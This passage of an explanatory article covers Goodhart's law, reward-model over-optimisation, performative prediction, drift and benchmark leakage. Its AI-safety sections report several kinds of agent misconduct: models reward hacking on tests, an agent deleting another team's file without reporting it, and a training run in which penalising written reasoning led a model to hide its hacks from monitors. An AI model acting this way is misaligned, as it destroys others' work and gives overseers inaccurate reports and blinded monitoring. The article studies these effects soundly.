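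In both of these cases the employer only chooses among people as they are. In the causal mechanism, whoever uses the measure intervenes and changes the system itself. Steele gives the example of wedding rings, whose sales might predict the number of births a year or so later. A government that wanted fewer births might restrict the sale of rings. This would do little to reduce births, even though the correlation was genuine, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying.

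An intervention can also break a relation that the planner understands well. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of windmills, which slow the wind around them. If a developer builds enough of them in one area, the earlier wind measurements no longer apply there.

The adversarial mechanism requires other agents with goals of their own. In a well-known but possibly untrue story, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it, which increased the number of both dead and live cobras. The authorities created the incentive in this case, but the mechanism does not require that. Manheim and Garrabrant connect Campbell's law with agents who already have their own aims and shape a measure because they know that someone else will rely on it.

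| Mechanism | What goes wrong | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores contain more luck than low ones | Selection by an imperfect score |
| Extremal | The learned relation is wrong for extreme cases | Selection that reaches unfamiliar cases |
| Causal | An intervention breaks the link between measure and goal | An action by whoever uses the measure |
| Adversarial | Others influence the measure for their own ends | Other agents with different goals |

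Only the adversarial mechanism depends on people responding to the target. An employer whose applicants were all honest would still face the other three, although people often explain Goodhart's law by cheating. Interventions and the responses of other agents can change the true relation between measure and goal, which is concept drift. Selection alone leaves that relation unchanged, although the user may have learned it badly.

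Real cases often combine several mechanisms. In Britain, the government intervened by changing the banking rules, and the banks then pursued their own profits under the new ones. McIntyre quotes an explanation of the monetary version of the law that also relies on the banks' response. According to this explanation, financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset. If a central bank restricts one kind of deposit, they can offer customers something similar that falls outside the definition.

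### Over-optimisation in AI training

Training an AI model means adjusting it, over many steps, to raise a score. When the score is a proxy, training optimizes the model heavily for that proxy. Developers would like to train chatbots on human judgement, but people can't rate the millions of answers that training requires. Developers therefore usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. It learns from a limited number of human comparisons, and its predictions serve as the score.

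Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied what happens to such a score in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring the true goal repeatedly would have required many human ratings, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, then optimised answers against these proxies in two ways. Best-of-n generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, while reinforcement learning adjusts the language model itself to produce higher-scoring answers.

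With enough optimisation the proxy score went on rising, but the gold score reached a peak and then fell. For best-of-n, this formula described the gain in the gold score well:

gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the original model would produce. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The coefficient α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly the improvement wears off. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. With larger reward models and more comparison data, the gold score rose higher before it fell.

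The most likely explanation for the fall is extremal error, in which strong selection finds answers unlike those the proxy learned from. Gaming cannot explain it, because in best-of-n a program picks the answer with the highest score. Simple regressional error, as in the employer's test, cannot explain it either, because there the expected true value always rises with the score. The experiment's gold standard was also a model, so the results show how one model departs from another and only suggest how a reward model departs from people.

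Since then, developers have widely used reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. The tests are also a proxy, and a model can sometimes pass them without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports results from the safety firm Gray Swan, which ran leading models through 25 scenarios that offered such shortcuts. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. Reward hacking rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Frequent cheating therefore can't be an unavoidable result of training against proxies, though the figures don't explain what the more successful developers did differently.

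### A penalty that hid the evidence

One way to catch reward hacking is to read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, because they often mention shortcuts there. The number of these mentions is then a proxy for the number of shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally put optimisation pressure on this proxy. Google meant to penalise the model for taking shortcuts, but the penalty also applied to its written reasoning.

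Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives the results. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have missed these increases and concluded that the penalty was working.

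If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. That is a decline of about 10%, much smaller than the 61% drop in hacking terms, perhaps because the model used fewer of these terms each time it mentioned a hack.

In a similar run, Google kept the training process from judging the written reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. It comes from one small run that was not part of any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. The model need not have intended to deceive. Training favours whatever lowers the penalty, and a model can lower it either by avoiding the shortcut or by not mentioning it. Dragan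 and Popa cite the case as a reason why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### When is a proxy still worth targeting?

A proxy can be worth targeting even when it is quite inaccurate. If the test's errors are only random, the employer who hires applicants with a score of 3 gets people who are, on average, 1.5 points more able than those hired at random. The employer should expect these applicants to be less able than their scores, but has no reason to give up the test.

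Gaming does not always make a test useless either. Suppose the applicants start paying for coaching that raises their scores but not their ability:

- If coaching adds one point to every score, the test is as informative as before, and a score of 4 now means what 3 used to mean.
- If coaching adds points that vary at random around zero, with variance 2, a score of 3 implies an expected ability of 0.75 instead of 1.5.
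- If coaching adds 6 − 2V points, so that the weakest applicants gain most, the score becomes 6 − V + e. The highest scorers are then, on average, the least able.

Only in the last case would the employer do better to hire at random. The amount of gaming matters less here than who does it. (The coaching may still waste the applicants' time and money, which is a cost even when the employer loses nothing.)

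The strength of the pressure also matters. Manheim and Garrabrant note that an extreme intervention can achieve less than a moderate one, and the gold scores of Gao and colleagues followed the same pattern under heavy optimisation. Anyone optimising a proxy therefore needs to know roughly where further optimisation starts to harm the goal. The proxy score can't be used to find that point, because it keeps rising past it. Finding it takes some direct measurement of the goal, or at least a second measure that is not a target. Google could see that its penalty had misfired because it also examined the model's solutions.

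A target may be useful for reasons that have little to do with the correlation. Hotson argues that the British government adopted its monetary target mainly to restrain public spending and to press the Treasury to raise interest rates sooner. But a target adopted for discipline can still mislead a government that follows it closely. The Thatcher government raised the Bank's lending rate to a record 17% in November 1979. It began cutting the rate the following July, although the money supply measure it was targeting was still growing too fast, because it accepted that policy had been tight enough. Critics blamed the policy for deepening a recession.

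In *The Objectives for, and Conduct of, Monetary Policy in the 1990s*, Goodhart (1992) recalled that the Treasury had once treated control of broad money as an almost infallible route to stable prices, but after the target was discredited, it insisted that broad money contained no useful information at all. The target's failure did not justify that conclusion, because a measure too unreliable to use as a target may still improve a forecast.

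## What happens when a model's predictions change the outcomes?

A forecast can change the outcome it forecasts, even if nobody has set a target. If a bank expects an applicant to default, it may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. This example comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the term for predictions whose use changes the distribution being predicted. As in Lucas's critique, a relation in the data changes because people act on it. Here the policy is the model itself, so each new version can change the data again.

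### Stable and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. The distribution map, D(θ), gives the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. In ordinary prediction, D(θ) is the same for every θ. The performative risk of a model is its expected error on the data that it produces itself:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ)

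Z is a case, consisting of inputs and an outcome, and ℓ is an error measure such as squared error. Changing θ changes both the forecasts and the cases.

Perdomo and colleagues call a deployed model performatively stable if no other model would have a lower error on the data that the deployed model produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. They call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's error on the data that it would itself produce.

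A numerical version of one of their examples shows the difference. Suppose half of a school's pupils are in group A and half in group B. If teachers had a forecast of 50% for every pupil, 70% of group A and 30% of group B would pass an exam. But teachers encourage pupils with better forecasts more, so a forecast above 50% raises a group's pass rate by a fifth of the gap, and a forecast below 50% lowers it by a fifth of the gap.

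| Model | Forecast, group A | Pass rate, group A | Forecast, group B | Pass rate, group B | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 16.7% | 23.3% | 0.1833 |

In general, if the forecasts are 0.5 ± θ and the pass rates are 0.5 ± (μ + εθ), the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). Here μ and ε are both 0.2. The optimal model's forecasts are wrong for both groups, but they push the pass rates further from 50%, which makes results easier to predict. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025) found the same trade-off in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*. When outcomes respond positively to predictions, minimising performative risk can favour exaggerated forecasts.

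"Optimal" therefore describes only the forecaster's error. In the example, the optimal model is worse for group B than the stable one. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the theory leaves out the option of deploying no model. The theory therefore cannot be used to measure whether deployment helped anyone.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the loss, stable and optimal models are close when predictions have weak effects. In other cases, a stable model can be far from optimal, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. The optimal model is also harder to find. An analyst can check whether a model is stable using only the data that model produces, but Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that checking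 optimality requires knowing what data every other model would have produced.

### When does retraining settle down?

Suppose a model forecasts a single number θ, and the average outcome is then 10 + εθ. At each retraining, the owner sets θ to the latest average outcome, which minimizes squared error on those data. The table starts from a forecast of zero.

| ε | Successive forecasts | What happens |
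|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Approaches 20 |
| −0.5 | 0, 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | Approaches 6.67 |
| 1.5 | 0, 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25 | Grows without limit |
| −1.5 | 0, 10, −5, 17.5, −16.25 | Swings more and more widely |

The stable forecast satisfies θ = 10 + εθ, so it equals 10/(1 − ε). Each retraining multiplies the forecast's distance from this value by the size of ε. When ε is 0.5 or −0.5, the distance halves each time. When the size of ε exceeds 1, a stable forecast still exists (−20 for ε = 1.5 and 4 for ε = −1.5), but retraining moves the forecast further from it unless the forecast starts there. If ε is 1, the forecast rises by 10 each time and no stable value exists. If ε is −1, the forecast alternates between 0 and 10.

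With ε = 0.5, someone who watched the average outcome go from 10 to 15 to 17.5 might conclude that the outside world was drifting. In fact, the only thing that changed was the model. (The stable forecast is also optimal in this example, provided that the forecast affects only the average outcome and not how widely outcomes vary around it.)

For more complicated models, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

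ε < γ/β

- ε is the sensitivity of the distribution, the most that it can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. They measure the movement by the "earth mover's distance", which is how far one must shift the cases, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. If γ is large, the error rises steeply as the parameters move away from the best fit, which holds the best fit in place when the data change.
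- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change. If β is large, a small change in the data can pull strongly on the fit.

For the squared error in the worked example, γ and β are both 2, so retraining is guaranteed to converge if the size of ε is below 1. Otherwise it may still converge, but Perdomo and colleagues show that it sometimes doesn't.

Retraining may never converge if outcomes react abruptly to predictions. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. With each retraining, the forecast then alternates between 1 and 0, and no stable model exists. Traffic after a concert can behave similarly. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a navigation system that sends so many drivers down the road it predicts will be fastest that the road becomes congested.

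### When the outside world changes too

Perdomo and colleagues assume that a given model always produces the same distribution. In practice, outcomes also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. Lee and Zrnic (2026) combine both causes in *Partially Performative Prediction*:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t

P_t is a distribution that changes over time regardless of the model, and α_t is its share of the total. The condition for retraining to work becomes ε < γ/((1 − α)β), where α is the smallest value that α_t takes. A larger α makes this condition easier to meet, because fewer cases react to the model.

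In the worked example with ε = 1.5, suppose only half of the cases react to the forecast and the other half have an average outcome of 10. The overall average is then 10 + 0.75θ, and with repeated retraining the forecast approaches 40 instead of growing without limit.

But feedback can also amplify outside changes. Suppose the average for the cases that don't react starts to rise by 1 per period, which directly adds 0.5 per period to the overall average. If nobody reacted to the forecasts, a model retrained every period would be 0.5 too low. With feedback, each higher forecast also raises the next outcomes, so forecasts and outcomes eventually rise by 2 per period and the model is 2 too low each period. Most of the drift then comes from the model, although an outside change started it.

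Lee and Zrnic prove that the extra loss from retraining, compared with using the stable model at every step, is limited by how far the stable model moves in total. Retraining can therefore keep up with slow outside change but may do badly when the change is fast and unpredictable.

### Self-fulfilling, self-defeating and gamed predictions

A prediction is self-fulfilling if acting on it makes the predicted outcome more likely (positive ε in the worked example), and self-defeating if acting on it makes that outcome less likely (negative ε). Fybish and Susnjak (2025) illustrate both with hospital models in *When Predictions Shape Reality*. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, the hospital may prevent it by arranging follow-up care.

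Gaming is different because people change the inputs to get a better prediction. Suppose half of the lender's applicants without a stable job falsely claim to have one. The default rate among applicants who report a stable job rises from 5% to 6.7%, although nobody has become more likely to default. This is concept drift, because the same recorded input now implies a different risk. If these applicants had actually found stable jobs, some might have become safer borrowers.

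Perdomo and colleagues treat gaming as a special case of performative prediction. Gaming is also the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. Kehrenberg and colleagues stress that performative prediction is broader than gaming, since drivers who follow a navigation system change the traffic without manipulating anything.

### Good predictions can look bad

Suppose a hospital model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to develop septic shock. Without extra treatment, 60 of the flagged patients and 18 of the others would develop it. The model's positive predictive value, the share of its warnings that are correct, is 60%. Its sensitivity, the share of shock cases it flags, is 60 out of 78, or 77%.

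Now suppose doctors treat every flagged patient and prevent 45 of the 60 cases. The hospital's records will show shock in only 15 of the 100 flagged patients. The positive predictive value will appear to be 15%, and the sensitivity 15 out of 33, or 45%. A monitor would show a serious loss of accuracy, even though the model is just as good as before at identifying patients who need treatment.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) measured this effect in simulations. When the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points and the model stayed the same, the observed data understated the model's sensitivity by about 40% and its positive predictive value by about 65%.

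Retraining on such data can be dangerous, because the new model learns that the warning signs are harmless. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this problem with a score for pre-eclampsia, a serious complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which lowers their risk. If analysts refit the score to the resulting records, the refitted score will underestimate the risk for women with the same characteristics, and doctors may stop treating them.

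A model's scores can still lead to undertreatment after they converge. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues imagine a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. The score might settle at 30% because that score prompts a milder treatment, which brings the risk to exactly 30%. The score is accurate, but the patient receives less treatment than the untreated risk would justify.

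### Harmful predictions can look good

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe the opposite case in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. A cancer centre has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer but wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and then treats only the patients with the best prospects, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws it from the patients who benefit most.

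With some invented survival rates and equal numbers of both kinds of patient, the results might look like this:

| | Before the model | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | All | Slow-growing tumours only |
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises because the two groups' survival rates now differ more. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, harmful models could also raise the AUC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

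A change in a model's AUC can indicate benefit or harm, depending on how the model is used. If a hospital uses a model to give high-risk patients a treatment that nobody received before, a fall in the AUC indicates a benefit and a rise indicates harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this for a simple setting where the model divides patients into two groups, the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. They don't recommend using changes in the AUC to evaluate new models.

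Calibration, the agreement between forecast and observed rates, is more informative here. The cancer centre's model forecast 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived. In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, treatment decisions either stayed the same or changed only where treatment makes no difference. It is therefore a bad sign if a model meant to improve treatment is still perfectly calibrated after deployment.

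Retraining removes this warning. The centre's new model would predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, which is correct as long as those patients go untreated. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar illustration. A hospital offers a form of artificial lung support only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives certain transplant patients a 9% chance, so they don't receive the support and die. After retraining, the model gives such patients 0%. Even if the technology later improved enough to save them, the hospital's records would not show it.

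Even a prediction that didn't affect the result may prevent learning. Some of these patients would have died anyway, but once the hospital has refused treatment, nobody can tell which ones. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls predictions "operative" self-fulfilling prophecies when they change only how the outcome came about.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Sometimes acting on a prediction hides the outcome. Suppose the lender refuses everyone without a stable job. Its remaining borrowers default at the forecast rate of 5%, so the model looks accurate. If the true default rate among the refused applicants fell from 20% to 4%, the lender would go on turning away good customers and would never find out, however much data it collected on approved loans.

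Medicine has a similar problem called verification bias. As Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, the result of a diagnostic test can determine who gets the biopsy that would confirm whether the test was right.

The lender could solve its problem by approving a few applicants at random. If it lends to 100 of the 2,000 applicants without stable jobs, it can estimate their default rate with a standard error of about four percentage points. If the true rate is 20%, it should expect about 20 defaults in exchange for this estimate.

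### Holding out cases and randomising decisions

A hospital can run a model without showing staff the results, which lets it measure the model's accuracy before the predictions affect anyone. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends this "silent deployment" as a first step. Once doctors see the predictions, the hospital needs another source of outcomes that the predictions haven't affected.

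Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a holdout set, a random group of patients who receive normal care without a risk score. Analysts then fit the next version of the score to this group alone. Patients who had a score but went untreated are no substitute, because the score may have influenced their doctors' decisions not to treat them.

The group must be large enough to train an accurate model, but everyone in it loses the benefit of the current one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the total loss can grow in proportion to N^(2/3) for a population of N, under assumptions about how fast risks drift and how models improve with more data. A population eight times as large then has about four times the total loss, or half as much per person. They argue that the alternatives to withholding scores from a group expose everyone to inaccurate scores. Ansari and colleagues object that withholding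 a model may put patients at risk once it has become part of standard care. Developers often face this problem only after doctors already rely on a score. For example, family doctors in Scotland could already see one version of a score for emergency hospital admissions when its developers built the next, according to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*.

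If holding out patients is unacceptable, analysts can try to correct the records. Ansari and colleagues estimate how many bad outcomes the extra treatment prevented and add them back. In the septic shock example, treatment prevented 45 cases per 1,000 patients, and the model flagged a tenth of the patients. The correction raises the positive predictive value from 15% to 15% + 4.5%/10% = 60%, which is the true figure. This requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect, and nobody can fully test whether that estimate accounts for every difference between treated and untreated patients.

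Randomising the treatment avoids this assumption. Feng and colleagues studied a model that predicts readmission, where doctors can choose whether to schedule a follow-up appointment. If a hospital assigns appointments with known probabilities, analysts can weight each patient's outcome by the inverse of the probability of the option that patient received. The outcome of a patient who had a one-in-four chance of going without an appointment, and went without one, counts four times. Without randomisation, analysts have to estimate these probabilities, and the method fails if some patients had no chance of receiving one of the options. Such patients are more likely when a model is accurate and doctors follow it closely.

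In simulations by Feng and colleagues, randomised data revealed a problem sooner when the change affected patients with appointments, but later when it affected those without, because randomisation left fewer patients in that group. A monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest when the change affected all patients, partly because the model's apparent accuracy had already fallen on deployment. In some other cases, it was one of the slowest.

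These methods estimate how accurate the model is. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial to find out whether using the model helps patients. In such a trial, some randomly chosen doctors or hospitals have access to the model and others do not. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that these trials can take years, during which the model may become outdated.

Randomisation can also show whether a model is causing drift. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing the range of an input into groups and assigning each group a fixed prediction, regardless of the model's output. After a set time, the predictions are swapped. If cases of a certain kind become more common whenever they receive a particular prediction, the predictions are probably the cause, because outside drift is unlikely to follow the same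 schedule.

The method detected strong effects well in simulated data, but it often missed weak ones when the time between swaps was short. It also raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs under some settings, although the significance level for each test was 1%. The method also requires giving some people arbitrary predictions, which may be harmless for film recommendations but not for medical warnings.

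A model that succeeds in a trial on one group may fail on another group that reacts differently to its predictions. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Performative Learning Theory*. In the worst case, people in the sample react in ways that make the predictions come true, while the wider population reacts in ways that make them wrong. Suppose that ε in the worked example is 0.5 in a pilot group and −0.5 in the population. Retraining on the pilot group leads to a forecast of 20, which is exactly right for that group. When the model is released to everyone else, the average outcome is 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 0. A larger pilot group would not have revealed the problem.

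Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how large such errors can be, and the limits become looser as more people respond to the predictions. They illustrate this using German employment records and a model that helps an agency decide which job seekers receive training. The more people the agency assigns to training because of the model, the less sure it can be that results from one region will hold for the whole country.

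## How does drift differ from overfitting?

A model can also perform worse than expected when nothing around it has changed, because it was never as accurate as it seemed. Overfitting causes this: the model fits chance patterns in a particular sample, so its measured performance exceeds its true performance. Overfitting is an error about the original distribution and is present from the day of training, whereas drift is a difference between that distribution and a later one. A model with no overfitting can therefore still suffer from drift.

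Suppose the lender had recorded applicants' postcodes instead of their jobs. The 10,000 past applicants come from 200 postcodes, 50 from each, and the true default rate is 8% everywhere. By chance, about three postcodes will have no defaults on record. If the lender uses each postcode's past rate as its forecast, it will forecast 0% for those three. On the past records, this model's expected squared error is 0.072, lower than the 0.074 from forecasting 8% for everyone. On new applicants from the same distribution, its expected error is 0.075, higher than that of the 8% forecast.

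Now suppose the default rate rises to 11% everywhere. The model's error rises to 0.100, and the lender's total disappointment has two parts:

0.100 − 0.072 = (0.075 − 0.072) + (0.100 − 0.075)

The first bracket is overfitting and the second is drift. Training on a hundred times as many old records would nearly eliminate the overfitting but leave the drift unchanged.

### Three gaps between two test scores

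Researchers guard against overfitting by measuring a model's error on a test set, a sample kept out of training. This works as long as the test set has no influence on the model. But researchers often try many models on the same test set and keep the best. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that the chosen model's test error then understates its true error, sometimes substantially. If 100 models are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the best of them will score about 83% on a test of 1,000 cases.

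Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, examined whether years of such reuse had spoiled two famous tests of image recognition. They built a new test set for each and split the difference between a model's old and new error rates into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L is the model's error rate, S is the original test set and D is the distribution it came from. S′ and D′ are the new test set and its distribution.

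- The adaptivity gap, L_S − L_D, is the overfitting to the original test set. It grows if researchers adapt their models to those particular cases.
- The distribution gap, L_D − L_D′, is the effect of distribution shift. It would remain even if both test sets were infinitely large.
- The generalisation gap, L_D′ − L_S′, is chance error in the new test set. Nobody had used that set to choose a model, so only its size matters. With 10,000 images, this error is at most about one percentage point in 95% of samples.

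### The rebuilt image tests

One of the two tests, CIFAR-10, has tiny images from ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. More than 15,000 papers report results on it, according to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. The other, ImageNet, has larger images and 1,000 classes. Recht and colleagues copied the original procedures as closely as they could. They took images from the same sources, limited the ImageNet images to those uploaded in a similar period, and gave the original instructions to the people who checked the labels.

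Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Yet the ranking of the models hardly changed, and straight lines described the results well:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

On CIFAR-10, a model that scored 90% on the old test would be expected to score 79.4% on the new images, and one that scored 95% would be expected to score 87.9%. A 5-point gain on the old test therefore corresponds to an expected gain of 8.5 points on the new one.

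This pattern counts against overfitting to the test set, since both slopes were above 1. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the same images, so overfitting should have given them larger adaptivity gaps. Part of their apparent progress would then have disappeared on new images, and the slopes would have been below 1.

A distribution gap can produce this pattern on its own. Recht and colleagues describe a model in which each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the new images are all harder by the same amount, every classifier loses accuracy and the ranking stays the same. The last column of the table applies this model to four ImageNet classifiers, with a single fitted value for the extra difficulty.

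| Classifier | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Predicted from difficulty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 73% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 67% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 43% |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 23.5% |

The fit is close, although Recht and colleagues caution that the true explanation may differ. They also acknowledge that they can't rule out an adaptivity gap of the same size for every model, which would leave the slope unchanged. A growing adaptivity gap could also go undetected if the distribution gap shrank faster as models improved.

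### Why were the new images harder?

The ImageNet team had shown each candidate image to several people and kept it if most of them recognised it as an example of the class. Recht and colleagues measured the share of people who selected each image and chose images for the new test set so that these shares matched those in the old one. Average accuracy on this matched set was 11.8 points lower than on the old test set, but when they used only the most often selected images, it was 2.1 points higher. A small change in how people choose images can therefore change accuracy by more than years of progress in the models.

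*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a flaw in the matching. Only about ten people had judged each image, so the measured shares depended partly on chance. Candidate images from the internet were worse on average than those already in ImageNet, so a candidate with a high measured share was more likely to have been lucky, like the job applicants with high test scores in the section on targets. When 40 people judged each image, the average share was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones.

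After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point average drop remained unexplained. Overfitting may account for some of that remainder, but measuring how much would require new images from exactly the original distribution. Overfitting could account for more than 3.6 points only if the remaining differences between the original and new distributions made the new images easier.

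### Why reuse did so little damage

Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) looked for the same problem in over a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, where contestants repeatedly check their progress on one test set and get their final rank from another. They too found little overfitting, as Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) report in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*.

Fregonara and colleagues then overfitted on purpose by choosing settings such as the learning rate directly on the test set. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks and compared this method with the accepted practice of choosing settings on separate validation data. Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy in all 40 combinations of model type and benchmark, but by less than 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 2.8 points at most. When they did this for every model, only two pairs of neighbouring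 models swapped places. When they did it for one model but not its rivals, that model overtook a competitor in 18 of the 40 cases. The inflation therefore matters most when some developers tune on the test set and others don't. Each choice was among only 30 random settings, and a more thorough search could overfit more.

One explanation for the small effect is that very little information passes from the test set into the final model. Suppose researchers learn only whether each new model beats the best so far. With 50 submissions and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible sequences of answers, so at most 14 million different models could come out of the process. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a bound on the gap between measured and true error:

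gap ≤ √(ln(2N/δ) / (2n))

N is the number of possible models, n is the number of test cases and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. The bound depends on N only through its logarithm, so even 14 million possible models add little to it. With 5,000 test cases, the bound is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points after the seventh improvement.

Bertran and colleagues tested the idea with AI agents that developed models for eight datasets. Agents that received only these yes-or-no answers did as well as those that saw full scores. A fresh agent given a 32-token description of the winning method could largely match the results without seeing the validation data. But agents overfit when they had access to the validation data and were told to maximise their score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data, and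 these advantages disappeared when another agent worked from a short description.

The protection also weakens when a benchmark reports results on many criteria at once. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that the test set needed for safe reuse can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. Its simulated attacks on four language model benchmarks inflated the top scores and could put the wrong model first.

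### Leaked questions in language model tests

Language models learn from huge collections of text, which may include the test questions and their answers. Learning the answers this way is the most direct form of overfitting, and the reassuring results for images don't apply to it. *Position* (2025), a critique of giving AI systems tests designed for humans, notes that rankings are stable only when all the models learned from the same data. Language models from different companies learned from different data.

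Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, repeated the rebuilding experiment for GSM8k, a popular set of school maths problems. They had people write 1,205 new problems and kept them private. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and those more likely to reproduce GSM8k's text tended to lose more. Unlike the ImageNet study, this one had a comparison that makes greater difficulty an unlikely explanation for the losses: the leading models of the time showed little or no drop, and human solvers found the new problems, if anything, slightly easier.

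A more recent study, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), looked for the leak directly by giving four publicly available models a few solved examples and one test question, then letting them keep writing after they had answered. Some went on to write other questions and answers from the same test that were not in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with their reference solutions, and in one case copied a typo. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

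The next table shows the models' average scores on 20 benchmarks, before and after the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong.

| Model | Original score | Score without credit for leaked questions |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. But the adjusted scores don't estimate true ability, because a model might have solved many of the leaked questions anyway. ERNIE's HumanEval score, for example, falls from 100% to under 4%, which is surely too low. A fairer estimate would need new questions of equal difficulty, as in the GSM8k study.

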